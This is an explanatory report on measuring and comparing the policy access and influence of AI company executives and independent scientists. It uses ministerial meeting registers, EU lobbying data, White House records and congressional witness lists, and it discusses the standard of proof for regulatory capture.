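# Measuring the Policy Influence of AI Company Executives and Independent Scientists

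## What policy reach means and whose reach is being compared

Policy reach is how far a person or group gets into policymaking, from a first meeting with an official to a change in the text of a law. Since 2023, executives of the companies that build the most capable AI models and scientists outside those companies have both pressed their views on governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Researchers and journalists have tried to compare the two groups' reach by counting meetings, invitations to hearings, submissions to public consultations, citations in official documents and quotations in the press. Others have interviewed insiders or traced individual provisions back to the people who first proposed them.

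Neither a meeting with a leader nor a law that matches someone's proposal is enough to show who had more influence. Suppose the head of an AI company spends an hour with a prime minister, and in the same month a professor's proposal for safety testing appears in a new law. Even though only the law is binding, the professor may not have had more influence. The ministry may have settled on testing a year before the professor wrote the proposal, and the company head may have used the hour to talk the prime minister out of a licensing scheme that nobody outside the room will ever hear about.

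### Access, voice, uptake and influence

Comparisons of policy reach often conflate access, voice, uptake and influence. Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting or an invitation. Voice is the chance to present views on the record, whether before a committee, in a written submission or in the press. Uptake occurs when a group's evidence, wording or proposal appears in an official document. Influence occurs when a group's action changes the outcome. Influence is much the hardest to measure because it alone requires a comparison with what the government would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe.

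Each step can occur without the next. Suppose a proposed rule would require AI developers to report serious accidents to a regulator within 72 hours. A chief executive who meets the minister in charge but discusses only a new data centre has access but no voice on the rule. If the executive later tells a parliamentary committee that 72 hours is too short, and the next draft keeps the same deadline, the executive has voice without uptake. A professor's submission asks the ministry to cover near misses as well, and the final rule does so and cites the professor. The professor has uptake but no influence on that point, because officials had already decided to copy aviation regulators, who routinely collect reports of near misses.

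*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Alexander Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court.

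A group need not go through the steps in order, either. A minister can read a scientist's paper and change a bill without meeting the scientist. A company can succeed by keeping an idea out of discussion, which leaves no draft, hearing or clause to examine. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for influence over which problems and options policymakers consider, and counts of events miss most of it.

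*Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) draws a related distinction between involvement, which a group chooses for itself, and access, which a gatekeeper grants. A written submission is involvement because it shows that the group made an effort, whereas invited testimony is access because someone in government wanted to hear it. Voice as defined above includes both, but a count of submissions is weak evidence of official interest, and a count of committee invitations is stronger evidence.

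Halpin and Fraussen add a third concept, prominence, for a group that policymakers take for granted as the voice of some constituency. A minister who wants to hear from "the AI industry" and automatically calls OpenAI is giving it access for reasons that may have little to do with its arguments. Halpin and Fraussen side with scholars who would measure influence itself one issue at a time, since the groups involved, their positions and their tactics differ so much between issues. A single score for "the influence of AI companies" would average over those differences.

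### Who counts as a builder and who as an outsider

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab executive is a chief executive, founder or senior policy officer who speaks for such a company. An independent scientist is a researcher whose main job is outside the AI industry.

Many people fit neither description cleanly. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) codes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, as both academia and tech industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes scholars who draw high salaries from large technology companies while publishing under a university's name, as well as company-sponsored doctorates and joint grant programmes. A workable rule is to code each person by their main post on the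 date of the event and flag any other ties.

| Mixed tie | Group | Flag to record |
|---|---|---|
| Joint post at a university and a company | Independent scientist if the university post takes up more than half of working time; otherwise industry | The company post |
| Former company employee, now in a research post elsewhere | Independent scientist | Employer, date of departure, any shares still held |
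| Academic with company research money | Independent scientist | Funder and amount, where known |
| Scientist on a company's staff | Industry; a lab executive only if also a founder, chief executive or senior policy officer | Job title |
| Former company employee with no research post | Neither group | Employer and date of departure |

Under the main-post rule, Bengio is an independent scientist with an industry flag. A stricter rule that excluded anyone who had ever taken company money would drop many of the field's best-known academics. A looser rule based on how people describe themselves would include scientists on a company's payroll. The main-post rule also has a weakness, because funding can bias scientists who don't work for the funder. In a 2016 essay in ProMarket, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned that universities have interests of their own and increasingly rely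 on corporate and government support, so no discipline is wholly immune from bias. The flags address this problem by letting an analyst run each count twice, with and without the flagged people. If the ranking of the two groups changes, the result depends on how those people were coded.

Most existing datasets use broader categories. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "industry" to cover AI developers, firms that deploy AI, trade associations, cloud companies, and suppliers of tools and hardware. Birhane and colleagues study "Big AI", which combines OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI with older Big Tech companies such as Apple, Amazon and NVIDIA. Tran and colleagues sort commenters by a federal code for economic activity, so their business category includes any kind of firm, though they separate universities from civil society.

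Other classifications group scientists under civil society, a label for non-profit, advocacy and community organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, lists the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, two British scientific bodies, as civil society reviewers, alongside advocacy groups and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies. Its industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also Deloitte, IBM and thirteen other firms.

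Figures built on such categories do not directly compare lab executives with scientists, but they can still set limits. If an "industry" category that covers every frontier company accounts for 30 of 50 meetings, lab executives took part in at most 30 of them, and possibly far fewer.

### What a fair count needs

Before counting events, a researcher has to decide who belongs to each group, what to divide the totals by, what period to cover, and how to treat events that both groups attend. To see how much these choices affect the comparison, suppose a country has 8 lab executives and 200 independent scientists who work on AI. Over one year, ministers hold 19 meetings with one executive each and 15 with one scientist each. They also hold one round table with 5 executives and 25 scientists.

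| Measure | Lab executives | Independent scientists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 8 | 200 |
| Attendances | 24 | 40 |
| Events with at least one member present | 20 | 16 |
| Attendances per person | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Scientists lead in attendances, 40 to 24. Executives lead in events, 20 to 16, because the round table now counts once for each side. Executives also lead per person, by fifteen to one. All three comparisons are correct. The totals measure how much of what ministers hear comes from each group, while the per-person rate measures how much easier it is for a member of one group to get access to ministers. A newspaper could use the same diary to run either "scientists outnumber executives in ministers' offices" or "executives fifteen times as likely to get a seat", though the second headline would confuse a rate with a likelihood.

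The rate also depends on the denominator. If the analyst counts only the 25 scientists who work on policy, and those 25 did all the attending, the scientists' rate rises to 1.6 and the executives' lead shrinks to less than two to one. But counting only people who got in leaves out everyone who tried and failed. For access, the most informative denominator would be the number of people who asked for a meeting. Crowding also matters. *Standing in a crowded room* (2020) starts from the expectation that the more interest groups are active in a field, the less access each of them gets. A few company heads and a few hundred professors do not face the same competition for meetings.

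Studies often make choices like these. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments on US federal AI proposals and kept 2,664, chiefly by dropping 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written about 80 per cent of the dropped comments. The filter makes sense for a study of the evidence that commenters cite, but it would badly distort a study of who takes part. Businesses were the largest group in the remaining sample, but universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length. The period studied also matters. The six Senate hearings that Leach analysed all took place in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority, and the results may not hold under a different majority.

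### Regulatory capture and its standard of proof

Writers on AI policy often cite company access as a sign of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation toward its interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its ...". In his model, established firms want strict rules because they keep rivals out. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI still use the term in this sense, which leaves a chief executive who asks for licences open to the charge. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest, so weak rules, or none, can also qualify. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 groups and individuals with expertise in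 AI policy. Most did not think that US policy had been captured, though many were worried about the level of industry influence.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), the most careful account of what would prove capture, calls an industry's gain from a rule "deeply insufficient" evidence. The gain could result from coincidence or a mistake, or the rule could serve both the public and the industry. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) applies the same warning to several generations of research that found agency decisions in line with industry wishes. Few of those studies could rule out other explanations, such as ordinary representation or a reasonable weighing of the facts about different firms. Suppose a government exempts small AI models from testing, as every company had asked. Officials may have given way to pressure, but they may also have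 judged small models harmless or had too few inspectors to test them.

To claim capture, on this standard, a researcher must do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

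The third requirement is close to the definition of influence given above. Preference matching, which compares a group's requests with the final text, mainly helps assess the second requirement. Process tracing mainly helps assess the third, by testing rival explanations against dated drafts and meetings.

Even a famous piece of evidence can fall short of this standard. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains one interested observer's prediction and no evidence of what the commission later did. They have doubts even about the case that comes closest to their standard, the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of entry into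 the airline business. A leaked company memo boasting of a coming victory in Brussels or Washington would have the same limits as Olney's letter.

Arguments from incentives are weaker still. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that technology rules bring concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, so companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This is a sensible ground for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether companies shaped any particular AI rule.

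The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead researchers to miss some real capture. The hardest part is defining the public interest. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter's essay in ProMarket suggests statutory intent as one possible measure, but that helps little where a legislature has passed no statute on AI. Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values, and their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak where regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong where the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing the regulation. They accept that interests other than industry can also shape rules to benefit themselves,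 so a claim that scientists had steered AI policy toward their own funding or theories would have to meet the same test.

### Where AI policy is made and what governments publish

The three jurisdictions make policy differently and publish different records of it. In the United States, Congress passes statutes, the president issues executive orders, federal agencies write binding rules after public comment, and the states pass their own AI laws. Most agencies post proposed rules and the comments on them online, and congressional committees release recordings and transcripts of hearings. Lobbyists file quarterly reports on their spending and subjects, which name the chamber or agency they contacted but not the official, and no law requires the president to publish a visitor list. In the United Kingdom, the government drafts most bills and Parliament amends them, though much AI policy has taken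 the form of white papers, action plans and agreements with companies, which need no vote. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a brief note on the topic, and parliamentary committees publish the evidence they receive. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt them, often after closed three-way talks. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, leaves much of its detail to codes of practice and technical standards. Commissioners, senior Commission officials and members of the Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists, and a public register lists organisations' declared lobbying budgets, but national governments disclose much less about how they reach their positions in the Council. None of the three jurisdictions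 routinely publishes the meeting requests that officials declined.

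## Meetings with heads of government, ministers and officials

A meeting is direct evidence of access, because someone in government has to agree to it. Governments announce a few meetings and list many more in registers. The rest become public only if journalists find them. Records are most complete for British ministers and much less complete for American presidents.

### Presidents and prime ministers

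The heads of the leading AI companies met government leaders at both the White House and Downing Street in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The White House (2023) published a readout of a meeting on 4 May between Vice President Kamala Harris, senior officials and four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Joe Biden "dropped by" to stress that the companies had to make their products safe, but the readout does not record how long he stayed. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is a joint statement with the guests, so the official record of that meeting is partly the companies' own account.

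Biden met a group of outside experts in San Francisco on 20 June 2023. *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023) includes the White House's list of eight. Three were computer scientists: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University; Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI; and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Two were academics from other fields, the chemist Jennifer Doudna and the political scientist Rob Reich. The other three ran non-profit organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) described several of the guests as among Big Tech's loudest critics.

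Reporters left the room at 1:17 p.m. and Biden's motorcade left the hotel at 2:50, so the private discussion may have lasted up to an hour and a half. The experts therefore had a formal meeting with the president, while the four executives had a formal meeting with the vice president and a visit from the president. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) also mentioned an earlier discussion of AI with his council of science advisers, which included both academics and members from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

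The table lists these meetings with later ones that left a public record.

| Date | Leader | Guests | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Biden | Council of science advisers | Official |
| 4 May 2023 | Harris; Biden briefly | Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Pichai | Official readout and list |
| 23 May 2023 | Emmanuel Macron, French president | Altman | Press |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Official joint statement |
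| 1 June 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen, Commission president | Altman | Press |
| 20 June 2023 | Biden | Eight outside experts | Official list and opening remarks |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Sunak, von der Leyen, Harris and others | Company heads and scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, at the Bletchley Park summit | Official list of organisations |
| 13 March 2024 | Macron | French AI commission of academics and company staff | Official |
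| 21 January 2025 | Donald Trump | Altman and two investors in the Stargate data-centre project | Televised announcement |
| 4 September 2025 | Trump | Altman, Nadella, Pichai and other technology heads, at dinner | Partly televised |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump | Altman, Pichai and others, at a dinner for Xi Jinping | Press |
| 28 September 2026 | Trump | Amodei, alone | Press |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump | Amodei, the president of OpenAI and other technology heads, at lunch | Press; seating chart posted by Trump |

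A list like this over-represents meetings that somebody wanted to publicise. A president who gives a lunch for billionaires will publicise it, but a professor's half-hour in the Oval Office might go unreported. The absence of scientists from the last rows is therefore weak evidence that Trump met none. The list also leaves out contact not labelled as a meeting about AI. For example, the day before Biden saw the experts in San Francisco, he attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a director of Microsoft, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

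The entries also differ a good deal in the access they record. *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Elon Musk were at Trump's own table at the dinner for the Chinese leader. Altman, Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also attended, but guests at a state occasion do not necessarily speak with the host. Amodei had a much better chance to press a case when he met Trump alone, as Barmann (2026) reported in *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch*. The next day's lunch had 31 guests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) published the names that morning, before the lunch, in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, so their list is good evidence of whom the White House invited but slightly weaker evidence of who came.

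Those two days in September 2026 also show that meeting a leader can be weak evidence of influence. Earlier that month Amodei had called on the leading firms to slow AI development. The day after Trump and Amodei met privately, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Trump also said that the company leaders had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of their technology. Amodei may have won those reviews, or the companies may have offered them to avoid a law. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger of runaway AI, were at the same lunch. Counting the lunch as access for "the industry" therefore groups together people who were asking for different things.

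### Counts of British ministers' meetings

Most counts of company access in the UK start from the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish every quarter. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found 161 meetings between technology representatives and the British government from July to December 2024, the Labour government's first six months. Ministers held 90 of them with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and 24 with two lobby groups, TechUK and the Startup Coalition. Senior officials at two departments held the other 47 with the same five companies.

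The total comes to about six meetings a week, but it can't be used to compare AI company executives with independent scientists because it excludes academics. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, while including meetings with Amazon or Apple that may have had nothing to do with AI. A January 2026 Guardian count reportedly found 639 ministerial meetings with technology companies and 27 with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The gap suggests that the number of meetings with technology companies is a poor proxy for the number with frontier AI companies.

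Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) selected meetings by subject instead. It found 42 AI-related contacts with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. Governments had far more AI business in 2025, so the number would have risen even if every group had kept the same share of meetings. The increase is therefore weak evidence of which groups gained a larger share.

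The group's Scottish data come closer to answering that question. Of 103 contacts since 2022, 63 per cent involved someone who advocated more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9 per cent included discussion of its risks. These categories still need careful interpretation, because a company can favour both wider use of AI and strict testing, and a scientist may also ask for more infrastructure, such as a publicly funded supercomputer.

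Transparency International UK also cites a count by another campaign group, Spotlight on Corruption, which found that businesses made up 79 per cent of the organisations that lobbied the UK government on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Only two community groups and no environmental organisations appeared in the records of ministers' meetings. This is good evidence of uneven access on a policy that affects local land and energy, but it doesn't show how the government treated AI scientists.

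### A worked count from one quarter

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy in 2025. Its file of ministers' meetings for January to March of that year (DSIT, 2025) has a row for each minister at each meeting, with the date, the guests and a line on the purpose. Readers can use it to compare frontier AI companies directly with independent researchers.

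The simplest count includes only meetings about AI with a single company or a single named academic. Eight rows are meetings with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and four are with academics: Li, Wendy Hall of Southampton, Tim Watson of the Alan Turing Institute and Claire Craig of Oxford. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which had three more such meetings under its own name, so the table gives the company figures with and without those three. Some rows list several people and others list only an organisation, which counts as one attendee.

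| Measure | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The same plus the rest of Google | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows, single company or academic | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Attendees in those rows | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Rows, with one round table added | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Attendees, with one round table added | 10 | 15 | 19 |

At the round table on 20 March 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met 30 people from American universities and companies. Fifteen came from universities or the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. Two came from Google and one from Meta, and most of the rest worked in investment or at other technology firms. Including this one row in the count changes a company lead of 13 to 4 into an academic lead of 19 to 15.

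Both totals are correct, but the second is a poor guide to access. If the round table lasted an hour and everyone spoke equally, each guest had two minutes. Few of the 15 academics specialised in AI. Mykel Kochenderfer, Max Lamparth and Anka Reuel did, but Drew Endy is a bioengineer and Amy Zegart is a political scientist. Counting only the three AI specialists reduces the academics' total from 19 to 7 and puts the companies ahead again.

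The minister's rank also matters. Kyle, who sat in the cabinet, took seven of the eight single-company meetings. On 10 February, the first day of the AI summit in Paris, he saw Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind separately. Of the four academics, only Li met Kyle. The other three had introductory meetings with a junior minister, Feryal Clark.

Li is also a difficult case for the main-post rule. The file describes her as an academic at Stanford, but by then she was chief executive of World Labs, an AI start-up she had co-founded. If an analyst counts her as industry, no independent academic met alone with Kyle about AI in those three months.

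Counting ministers' meetings with individual universities or scientific bodies about AI, or computing for it, raises the academic side from 4 rows to 10, ahead of the 8 for the three frontier companies. This broader definition of scientific access adds six rows: the Universities of Bristol and Oxford, the Royal Society twice, the Alan Turing Institute and an Indian research institute. But several of these meetings concerned money or buildings, including plans for an AI and health institute near Oxford or Cambridge. A comparison that includes these institutions should also include the wider industry. Kyle alone had more than 20 single-company meetings touching on AI with firms outside the first column, among them Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon.

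Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) gives an independent count of 15 meetings between Kyle and seven companies in the same quarter, up from 10 in the quarter before. The official file gives the same total if the round table and a public question-and-answer session linked to Google are excluded. Seven of the 15 meetings were with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

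Small faults in the files can shift the totals. Two Google rows don't name an organisation, so only the meeting description shows who attended. A round table with the creative industries on 10 March appears twice because both Kyle and Clark attended. One of the four Anthropic rows records the signing of an agreement that Kyle and Amodei had discussed three days earlier, so the rows do not represent four separate conversations. The following quarter's file from DSIT (2025) dates one meeting to 2023.

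Outside researchers sometimes attended the same meetings as the companies in the second quarter. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, joined Google DeepMind at a round table on jobs on 15 May. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, sat on the government's AI Energy Council with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI met ministers without other guests at least three times, twice with Kyle in April and once with Maggie Jones, another minister, in May. In the first quarter, too, researchers had attended in groups while OpenAI had attended alone.

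### Contacts that the British lists miss

The quarterly files cover ministers' meetings, but special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers, do not have to declare meetings with companies. Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*, which carries a Guardian investigation, describes 16 meetings that Varun Chandra, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's business aide, held with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed regulatory changes, AI and Trump's second administration. The meetings came to light through freedom of information requests, according to Eastern Eye, and at one meeting Chandra offered to help Oracle's British head meet the prime minister.

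Chandra appears in the official record when a minister is also present. The DSIT file for April to June 2025 lists him at an AI round table with Kyle, Google, Microsoft and eight other companies. If he discussed AI with the same companies twice, once with a minister and once without, only the meeting with the minister would appear on the public list.

Ministers need not report contact by WhatsApp, email or unplanned phone calls. Transparency International UK cites Palantir, an American data company, which lobbied a health minister by WhatsApp about using its software on family doctors' records. The separate register of lobbyists adds little information, because it covers only people who lobby for paying clients, not companies' own staff. At most 4 per cent of the organisations in departments' meeting lists appear on it.

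In one table in Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025), group events made up about 78 per cent of business contacts with ministers, but individual meetings made up 88 per cent of those with senior officials. These figures cover businesses in general, a much wider category than AI companies. If AI companies follow the same pattern, counting only meetings with ministers misses a large part of their one-to-one access.

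A company can also gain access by hiring someone who already knows the officials and how they work, which a count of meetings cannot capture. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), a letter the committee's chair sent to the AI minister in September 2026, called this a clear conflict of interest.

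Missing records can hide scientists' access too. On 29 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that employs researchers to test advanced models, wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. Researchers inside government and academics who serve as departmental scientific advisers can reach ministers without appearing as outside visitors. The undisclosed contacts that have since become public may involve companies more often than scientists partly because journalists ask for ministers' messages with companies such as Amazon, and those requests will not reveal messages with academics.

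### Commission officials and members of the European Parliament

The EU figures that campaigners cite most often come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that opposes corporate lobbying. In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, it examined published records of that year's meetings on AI. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings, of which 84 (86 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups, and one with an academic or research institute. For members of the European Parliament, or MEPs, the corporate share was 66 per cent, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022.

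Only one of the 97 meetings was with academics, which is striking, but the definitions and disclosure rules limit what this proves. "Industry" included every company and trade association with an interest in AI, so OpenAI counted in the same way as a bank that used its products. In 2023 the Commission had to publish the meetings of commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments, but not those of the middle-ranking officials who draft most of the text. For most of that year, only MEPs with a formal role, such as leading the work on a bill, had to disclose their meetings.

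The registers record meetings with people who represent an interest, so they do not show the advice a professor gives by sitting on a Commission expert group or carrying out a study for the Commission. The 86 per cent is therefore a sound measure of how far business dominated senior officials' declared lobby meetings on AI, but a weaker guide to all the advice the Commission received.

Large technology companies had been building relationships in Brussels for years before OpenAI began its lobbying campaign there. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* counted 3,363 high-level Commission meetings on digital issues under Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission president from 2014 to 2019. No other policy area drew as much lobbying. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the ten companies with the most published meetings.

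Since January 2025 the Commission has required many more of its managers to publish their meetings. That should make new counts more complete, but they can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If the number of recorded AI meetings doubled between 2024 and 2025, some of the increase would come from officials who had not had to report before. To measure a trend, analysts should count only the meetings of commissioners and senior staff covered by both sets of rules.

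When Transparency International EU compiled its report, Google declared €5.75 million a year in the EU's lobbying register, more than any other company. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's total declared spending at €151 million a year by 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. This money pays for staff who can follow every draft and request meetings with dozens of officials. Most independent scientists have no such staff and no spending to declare. Spending therefore helps explain why companies might get more meetings, but it doesn't measure how many they got or what resulted from them.

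### Visitor logs and lobbying reports in Washington

White House visitor logs give the visitor's name, the date and the person visited, but not the visitor's employer. An analyst using them to compare the groups' access to an American president therefore has to identify each visitor from other sources. The logs are also not always public. The first Trump administration stopped publishing them in 2017, and the Biden administration resumed publication but withheld some sensitive visits and all virtual meetings.

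Researchers who relied on White House logs alone could be misled about the two meetings of 2023. Altman and the other chief executives came to the White House in May, where a log could record them. The outside experts met Biden in a San Francisco hotel in June, so even a complete set of logs would show four executives and no scientists. Researchers can use the press pool's notes to correct this error, which would otherwise be hard to spot.

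Quarterly federal lobbying reports cover the work of registered lobbyists, and an employee has to register only if lobbying takes up at least 20 per cent of their work for the company over three months. A chief executive who occasionally meets the president will usually fall well below that threshold. A professor who gives advice without a paying client does not have to register.

The reports are most useful for tracking lobbying effort over time. OpenAI's show $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a group that monitors the US government, found that spending by the major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter of 2026, as criticism from both parties grew and regulation looked more likely. The timing suggests that some of the spending was a response to that pressure. A company may spend the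 most when it is losing the argument, so higher spending is poor evidence of greater influence.

### Investment, public services and regulation

Governments can reasonably reply to these counts that ministers meet AI companies because they want data centres, jobs and better public services, and that many of the meetings have little to do with regulation. The DSIT file for early 2025 partly supports this. It lists eight single-company meetings with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One meeting description mentions regulation and two others mention AI policy. The other five refer to the government's plan for AI growth, its agreement with Anthropic, infrastructure or public services. Three additional meetings with Google were about the growth plan, investment and the digital transformation of government.

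The same objection applies to the scientists. Hall, Watson and Craig met Clark to discuss "AI trends in academia", which is no more about regulation than a discussion of data centres is. Counting only the rows that mention regulation would exclude most of the evidence on both executives and scientists. Among the single-guest meetings, only one with Anthropic and none with an academic would remain, which is too few to support a comparison.

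The subjects of these meetings are also hard to separate. Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 21 March covered regulation, public services and partnership with the private sector. Chandra discussed regulatory change with technology companies while the government was preparing energy subsidies and faster planning approval for data centres. The talk at Trump's lunch in September 2026 included self-regulation and local opposition to data centres, and Kinnard reports that the executives agreed to do more for nearby schools or to reduce energy costs. A company that a government wants as an investor can raise its concerns about a bill at a meeting arranged for another purpose. It may not need to if officials already worry that the company would invest elsewhere if a rule were strict.

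The reply therefore weakens the inference from meetings to influence over regulation, but not the finding on access. That finding is strong for DSIT in early 2025, when the leading AI companies had repeated one-to-one meetings with the cabinet minister responsible for AI, while academics more often met a junior minister or came as part of a large group. The Commission's 2023 figures also indicate greater access for industry as a whole. The comparison is less certain for heads of government, because the 2023 record includes a substantial meeting with outside experts and the later record depends heavily on what leaders and guests chose to make public.

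A count of meetings that omits the invitations ministers declined cannot show whether ministers preferred companies or companies asked more often. A freedom of information request for one quarter's declined invitations could show which is closer to the truth, at least for recorded invitations.

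## Witnesses at legislative hearings

Legislative hearings are the best-documented way that executives and scientists address policymakers, because they leave a transcript, while a meeting with a minister usually leaves only one line in a register. Witness lists also show what legislators want to hear or display, since committees choose their witnesses.

### How committees choose witnesses

In Congress, committee members and their staff suggest witnesses, and the chair decides whom to invite. The minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A committee can subpoena someone who refuses, but most people are eager to testify. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) argues that committees choose witnesses both to learn about a subject and to promote their party's agenda to the other politicians, journalists and voters who are watching.

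Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate's first hearing on the oversight of AI in May 2023, was unusually open about why senators wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he told Altman it was because he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise". A chair who hoped to show that AI needed rules had good reason to invite a chief executive who already agreed.

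In the UK Parliament, select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that examine a department or a subject. A committee normally begins an inquiry with a public call for written evidence. Its members then choose oral witnesses with advice from staff, partly from the people who submitted evidence. Members usually agree the list across party lines, so analysts can infer less about party strategy from it than from a congressional witness list. The process favours people who follow Parliament closely enough to submit evidence on time, which is easier for a company with a public affairs team than for a professor with a teaching load.

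In the European Parliament, the political groups' coordinators on each committee choose the topic of a public hearing, and the groups usually propose the speakers. A speaker list can therefore look balanced because groups with opposing views each chose an ally. Ordinary committees can't compel anyone to attend, but the Parliament can penalise a company that stays away. In February 2024 it withdrew the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined invitations to discuss conditions in its warehouses. Amazon would not appear in a count of speakers at those sessions, even though it had been invited to speak.

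### Who usually testifies in Congress

Ban, Park and You provide the best baseline for judging whether an AI hearing is unusual. They collected records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by matching their affiliations against more than a million names of organisations and agencies. About 3 per cent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

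| Type of witness | Share of classified witnesses, 1960–2018 |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
| Business (corporations, trade associations, agriculture) | 17.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Non-profit organisations | 7.5% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |
| All other types | 10.0% |

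Congress has heard from about two business witnesses for every researcher. Researchers' share of witnesses has grown over the decades, but it includes witnesses from think tanks, some of which take company money, so the share for independent scientists must be lower.

The mix of witnesses also depends on the hearing's purpose. In the House hearings on legislation that Ban and colleagues analysed, researchers, federal officials and corporations each made up a larger share of witnesses when no bill was attached. When a committee was considering a specific bill, it turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help committee members judge the bill's political prospects. Scientists are therefore more likely to testify while legislators are still exploring a problem than when they are settling the text of a bill. When different parties controlled the House and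 the presidency, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by about 2 points.

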